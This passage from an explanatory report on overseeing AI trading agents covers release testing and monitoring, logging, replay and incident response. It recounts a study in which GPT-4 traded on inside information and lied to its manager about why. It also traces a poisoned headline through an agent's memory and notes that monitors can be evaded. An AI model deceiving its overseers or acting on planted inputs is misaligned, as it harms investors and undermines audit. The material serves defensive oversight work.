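3. Two people who know how the defences work attack the agent for two days. If they succeed, the team fixes the cause and they try again.
4. The defences block no more than 2% of harmless documents, and the agent completes at least 75% of its ordinary tasks.
5. Approval ends when the model, a prompt, a tool or a vendor's version changes.

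The acceptable success rate depends on the loss from a successful attack. If outsiders make 100 attempts a year, a rate of 1% means one success a year on average. With the daily limit in place, the false takeover story costs the investor $400, which may be tolerable. For a coding agent that can release software by itself, one success could expose every customer's data. No realistic number of clean tests would justify that risk, so the first condition has to hold whatever the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

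Teams can follow such a rule and still get misleading results. They may count a crashed or timed-out run as a successful defence, or average the results of a safe task with those of a dangerous one. They may test the model without the harness, or test a system with safeguards that the released version lacks. If they train a filter on the same attacks they use to test it, a perfect score mostly shows that the filter has memorised them.

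Retesting until the agent passes is harder to notice, because each test looks fair by itself. Suppose an agent's true attack success rate is 3% and the team requires 60 attempts without a success. The agent will pass by luck 16% of the time. If the team makes a trivial change to the prompt after each failure and tries again, the chance of at least one pass in five rounds is 58%. The team should therefore record every failed round, and test any version that passes after several failures against a larger set of new attacks before release.

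## Monitoring a live system and reconstructing what went wrong

Release tests cover only the attacks and faults that somebody thought of. A live system will encounter others, and the team then depends on its records to notice a failure and find the cause. The team can't go back and log past events, so it has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

### What to record for each decision

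The records are good enough if an outsider can reconstruct a single decision from them without asking the agent. Suppose the investor's trading agent holds 300 Halden shares and buys 60 more on a Wednesday. The record of that order might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for this order | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with source and arrival time | "Regulator clears Halden pump", from a news aggregator, Monday 09:12; share price of $20, from the broker, Wednesday 10:31 | Harness |
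| Model and prompt version | Model identifier, settings, and hashes of the instructions and tool descriptions | Harness |
| Memory read and written | Read note 14, "Halden pump cleared, outlook positive", saved Monday 09:13 | Harness |
| Tool calls | Requests for the portfolio and the price, with the replies | Harness |
| Order and authorisation | Buy 60 shares at up to $20.20; passed all limits at 10:32 | Gateway |
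| Human intervention | None required | Approval software |
| Outside confirmation | 60 shares bought at $20 | Broker |
| Stated reason | "Clearance should lift sales", 90% confident | Model |

Only the last entry depends on the model reporting accurately. The harness can record the inputs because they all pass through it before reaching the model. It should record when each input arrived as well as the publisher's timestamp, since the agent could not have used a story before receiving it. For the coding agent, the equivalent record includes the commit it started from, the files it read, the commands it ran, the hashes of the packages it installed and its outgoing connections.

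Published studies record much less than this. In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues checked studies of trading agents for five elements needed to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose or authorisation, the model's version and configuration, and human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. The agent's reasoning was recorded most often, while human approvals and outside confirmation were among the least often recorded. One person classified the studies, often from summaries instead of full papers, so individual entries may be wrong. A broker's live system may also log more than a research prototype.

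Complete logs rarely need much storage. If the agent takes 200 steps a day and each context holds 50,000 tokens, or about 200 kilobytes of text, a full log takes 40 megabytes a day and about 10 gigabytes in a trading year. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because a complete log contains every secret that entered the context. The harness should replace known credentials with a label before writing each entry, and few people should be able to read the rest.

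The agent must not be able to change the log. The harness can send entries to a separate account that accepts new ones but doesn't allow edits. It can also include in each entry a hash of the one before:

hashₙ = hash(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute every later hash. An intruder who controls the whole log could do that, so a daily copy of the newest hash should be kept elsewhere, such as in an email account that the agent can't access.

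Existing record-keeping rules only partly cover agents. According to Ren and colleagues, American brokers must keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail that can recreate altered records, but this applies to the firm's books, not to an agent's internal log. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and firms to retain those logs for at least six months, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading.

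A team can find gaps in its log by practising reconstruction. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes that organisations take one real outcome that an AI system influenced and reconstruct it from checkable records within a short time. This can reveal a missing link between an order and a memory note before a loss occurs.

### Why the agent's explanation is only a claim

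An agent's explanation of an order is the easiest record to read, but the model generates it like any other text, so it may not match the process that led to the order.

Ren and colleagues describe an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn that put GPT-4 in the role of a stock trader, placed it under pressure and gave it inside information. In most runs GPT-4 used the information to trade. Its reports to the manager generally gave a false reason, so an auditor who relied on them would have accepted a false account. Even under the firmest ban on illegal trades, GPT-4 still made a very small number of them. GPT-4 is an old model and the scenario was designed to tempt it, so the result doesn't indicate how often current agents conceal their reasons.

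Explanations can also be wrong without any deception. In another study from the survey, models classified financial data and named the inputs that had mattered most. Their answers differed from those of SHAP, a statistical method that estimates how much each input contributes to an answer. A model's stated confidence can be unreliable too. When researchers scored leading models on prediction-market questions that resolved after the models were trained, every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made this worse. An investor who lets the agent buy more when it reports "90% confidence" should first check how often such calls have been right.

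Even reasoning that matches a model's behaviour may not reveal harm. In simulated markets where models set prices, the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level.

The explanation is still worth keeping as a lead. A reviewer who reads "Clearance should lift sales" can go to the headline about the pump and compare it with the regulator's own announcement.

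### Replaying a decision

A reviewer can test an explanation by rerunning the decision on the recorded inputs, with a simulated broker so that no real order goes out. But models often decide differently the second time. *Replayable Financial Agents*, a study reported by Ren and colleagues, reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three financial tasks. Leading models repeated their decisions 50–96% of the time. Small models almost always repeated theirs but were right only 20–42% of the time.

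If a decision normally repeats 80% of the time, one replay in five will differ even though nothing has changed. The reviewer therefore needs many replays under two conditions. Suppose the agent buys Halden in 16 of 20 replays with the headline and in 3 of 20 without it. The difference is 65 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20) ≈ 12 points

so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the agent sometimes buys without the headline, the replays can't prove that the headline caused Wednesday's purchase. If the headline never discourages a purchase, the probability that it was needed for this one is about (16 − 3) ÷ 16, or 81%.

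This works only if the same model is still available. If the vendor has replaced it, the new version may produce a different answer, and the reviewer can't separate the effect of the change from the others.

### Alerts and what they miss

Most useful alerts compare the agent's behaviour with a list, a record or its past behaviour, and ordinary code can make these comparisons without judging the model's intentions.

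| Alert | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A connection to an unusual destination | Data going to an unknown server | Data going to an attacker's account on an approved site |
| A new tool, or a changed description | A plug-in that gains the power to write | A tool that behaves differently under the same description |
| A change in the order rate | A loop that repeats orders | One large order, or a few bad ones at the normal pace |
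| Disagreement with the broker's records | Lost confirmations and false positions | A valid order based on a false story |
| A shift after a vendor update | A model that now sells more readily | A rare failure that ordinary days don't trigger |

The comparison with the broker's records should run after every order and again at the end of the day. In a fictional example from Ren and colleagues, an agent orders 1,000 shares and the broker fills only 800, but the agent records the full amount. Its books then show 200 shares it doesn't own, and later decisions will rely on them.

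A shift after an update is harder to identify, because the agent's behaviour also changes with the news. Suppose the agent normally decides to sell in 10% of its 200 daily decisions. The standard error for one day is about 2.1 percentage points, so a rise to 15% would stand out, but a bad day in the market could also cause it. To separate the two causes, the team can run the previous week's recorded inputs through the new version. If the share of sell decisions on those inputs rises by more than it normally varies between repeated runs, the update is the likely cause. The team can run this comparison alongside the nightly tests, in case the vendor updates the model unannounced.

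Canaries rarely cause false alarms, but most other alerts cause many, and in a large system these can bury the real ones.

### Ten malicious actions in a million

Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

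About 0.9% of the alarms are real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, and a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time. The detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 100,000 for half of its alarms to be real.

In staged review, a second, slower check examines only what the first one flagged, which leaves fewer alarms for a person to review. If the second check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, a person sees about 59 alarms a day, of which 8.6 are real. But the system then misses 1.4 malicious actions a day instead of 0.5.

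Automatic holds recover most of that loss. When the detector flags an irreversible action, such as a payment or a production release, the software delays it and sends it straight to a person. Suppose 20,000 of the day's actions are irreversible, including eight of the ten malicious ones. The detector then holds 7.6 malicious actions and about 20 harmless ones, so more than a quarter of the held actions are malicious. Everything else goes through the second check.

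| Arrangement | Alarms a person reads | Real ones among them | Daily review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 1,010 | 9.5 | 84 hours |
| Second check on every alarm | 59 | 8.6 | 5 hours |
| Second check, with holds on irreversible actions | 78 | 9.3 | 6.5 hours |

The holds also give a person time to respond to an alarm before the money leaves. Without them, the person may not read the alarm until an hour afterward. However, the holds delay about 20 legitimate actions a day, and an order that reacts to news may lose its value while it waits. If nobody responds, the software should cancel the held action instead of letting it through.

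These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes. If both look for suspicious phrases, the second will tend to repeat the first one's errors, so the second should use other evidence, such as the broker's records or the list of actions the task requires. The 95% also may not hold, since attackers who study a detector can often get past it. A private investor has a much easier problem, because with 200 actions a day the same detector would raise one false alarm every five days.

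A language model can serve as the second check, but it may rely on superficial clues. Ren and colleagues cite *ReguSim*, a simulation in which language models monitored trading agents for misconduct. Removing names that gave away each agent's role lowered the monitors' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 8–18 points. A simple trained classifier did better. The survey therefore proposes a design, not yet tested, in which an auditing agent can read the logs but not change them, runs on a different family of models from the agent it checks, and cites a record for every finding. Ordinary software would do the replays and comparisons, and a person would approve the result.

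### Monitors that read the model's internal activity

Some monitors ignore what the model writes and read the numbers it computes along the way. A common type is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on examples of this internal activity, such as runs with and without a planted instruction. In its simplest form it computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where each h is one of the model's internal values, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Such a monitor might notice an influence that the model's explanation leaves out.

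A monitor can detect that something influenced an agent without showing whether the influence caused harm. In a study that Ren and colleagues cite, a rival firm shifted a pricing agent's prices by changing how market data was presented, without changing the numbers. Probes could distinguish the attacked runs from the others, but that alone did not show which prices were harmful.

Anthropic already uses related tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, a member of the company's team that studies how models work internally, writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is going better. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

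Customers of a hosted model usually can't see its internal activity, so they depend on whatever monitoring the vendor runs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can train probes, but it would still have to deal with the base rate.

### One altered headline, traced through memory

On Monday the publisher's headline was "Regulator to rule on Halden pump next Tuesday". Somebody changed the aggregator's copy to "Regulator clears Halden pump". The agent read the altered copy, which led to the purchase of 60 Halden shares.

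| Day | What the agent did | Notes it read |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Saved note 14: "Halden pump cleared, outlook positive" | None |
| Wednesday morning | Bought 60 Halden shares at $20 | 14 |
| Wednesday evening | Saved note 17: "Regulator is clearing devices quickly", based on note 14 and two genuine stories | 14 |
| Thursday morning | Kept all its Halden shares, although its instructions are to sell 100 before any ruling | 14 |
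| Thursday afternoon | Bought shares in a supermarket chain | None |
| Friday | Bought $1,500 of shares in Corvane, another device maker | 17 |

On Tuesday the regulator rejects the pump, and Halden falls to $17. The account's 360 shares lose $1,080, and the gateway's loss limit stops new orders.

The reviewer works backwards from the loss. The record of Wednesday's order leads to note 14, which leads to the headline, and the publisher's page shows that the aggregator's copy was false. The reviewer then works forwards from the headline to everything that used it. Note 14 leads to the purchase, the missed sale and note 17, which leads to Corvane. The supermarket order used neither note, so it can stand.

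The missed sale is the easiest to overlook because it left no order, so it appears only if the harness also records decisions to do nothing. It also cost more, at $300 on 100 shares, compared with $180 on the extra 60 shares. The investor would have lost the remaining $600 anyway. Corvane's price has not moved, so a review of losses alone would not have found the purchase of its shares.

A link shows that the agent read a note, but the note may not have influenced the agent's decision. If the software loads every note into every context, all decisions after Monday will be linked to note 14, including the supermarket order. Replaying decisions with and without the note can show which ones it influenced, though doing this for hundreds of decisions takes a lot of computation. Ren and colleagues suggest testing reviews by planting a known fault, then counting how many affected decisions the reviewer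 finds and how many unaffected ones they wrongly flag. None of the studies Ren and colleagues reviewed has done this.

Failures are harder to trace in systems with several agents. On the *Who&When* benchmark, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%.

### Responding in order

The order of the response matters because some steps destroy what later ones need.

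1. Stop the agent. The investor uses the kill switch if the loss limit has not already stopped trading. A software company also pauses releases and any other agent that shares the same memory or credentials.

2. Preserve the records. Before anyone restarts or deletes anything, the team copies the logs, the agent's memory, its instructions and the tool descriptions. Deleting a disposable machine is good practice after routine work, but after an incident it destroys evidence. A company with zero retention can't ask the model's vendor for a copy. If a thief is using a stolen key at that moment, revoking the key comes first.

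3. Revoke credentials. The team replaces everything the agent could read, not just the keys it is known to have used. Changing a password may leave existing sessions open, so the team has to end those separately. In the Halden case nothing suggests a stolen key, but a new one takes a few minutes.

4. Trace the affected decisions, backwards to the cause and forwards to every order, release and note that relied on it. A person then decides what to do with each position. The false headline is not by itself a reason to sell Corvane, which may still be a reasonable investment.

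5. Repair the memory. The investor deletes note 14 and rewrites note 17 from the two genuine stories. Adding a correction would leave the false claim in later contexts, where the model might still use it. Restoring Sunday's copy of the memory is simpler if there are many affected notes, but it also discards the week's genuine ones. The agent's positions should come from the broker again.

6. Notify the people affected. The investor tells the broker and the aggregator, whose other readers may have received the same headline. A company may have to tell customers whose data leaked, and regulated firms face deadlines of hours or days.

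7. Add a test. The altered headline becomes a stored fault, with a genuine clearance as the harmless comparison. The agent should resume trading only when it waits for confirmation of the first and still reacts to the second.

### What examiners expect

American bank regulators have not set binding rules for AI agents. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models, with new guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the announcement by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI.

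Agents are still supervised despite the exclusion. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's vendor blog post *SR 26-2 lands*, banks' own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicted that examiners would still ask how a bank monitors and tests its agents. By June, examiners had started asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of the state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

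On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued more detailed federal guidance, a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence, so the term does not imply unusually capable systems. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

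For the more consequential agents, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and suspend a failing agent and recover afterwards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no enforceable standards. In August the OCC and another bank regulator, the FDIC, had shifted examiners' attention from process and documentation towards material financial risks, as Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports. Examiners may therefore offer little criticism of an incomplete log until it prevents a bank from explaining a loss.

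FINRA has been more specific about brokers. In its 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, it suggests that firms give AI agents narrow access, keep them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, log their activity in detail and make clear who can shut them down. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. A broker that followed all of these suggestions could not let its own agents place orders. Like the trading rules described earlier, FINRA's suggestions do not apply to customers who connect outside agents.

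Britain's principles on model risk already apply to AI models that inform a bank's decisions, and Canada's model-risk guideline, which explicitly covers AI, takes effect in May 2027. But none of the supervisory texts that Ren and colleagues reviewed prescribes a format for an agent's records or explains how an examiner should test the agent's account of a decision.

Regulators set firm deadlines for reporting incidents. American banks must tell their regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours, as Pape notes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026). In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025. Under DORA, a firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It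 must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

Under DORA, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves successful malicious access that could lead to data loss or crosses at least two other thresholds, such as costs above €100,000. The Act treats AI agents as part of a firm's computer systems and has no separate category for them. The theft of a deployment token could clearly qualify. It is doubtful whether a false story on a public website would, because the firm's systems may have worked as designed while its agent lost money.
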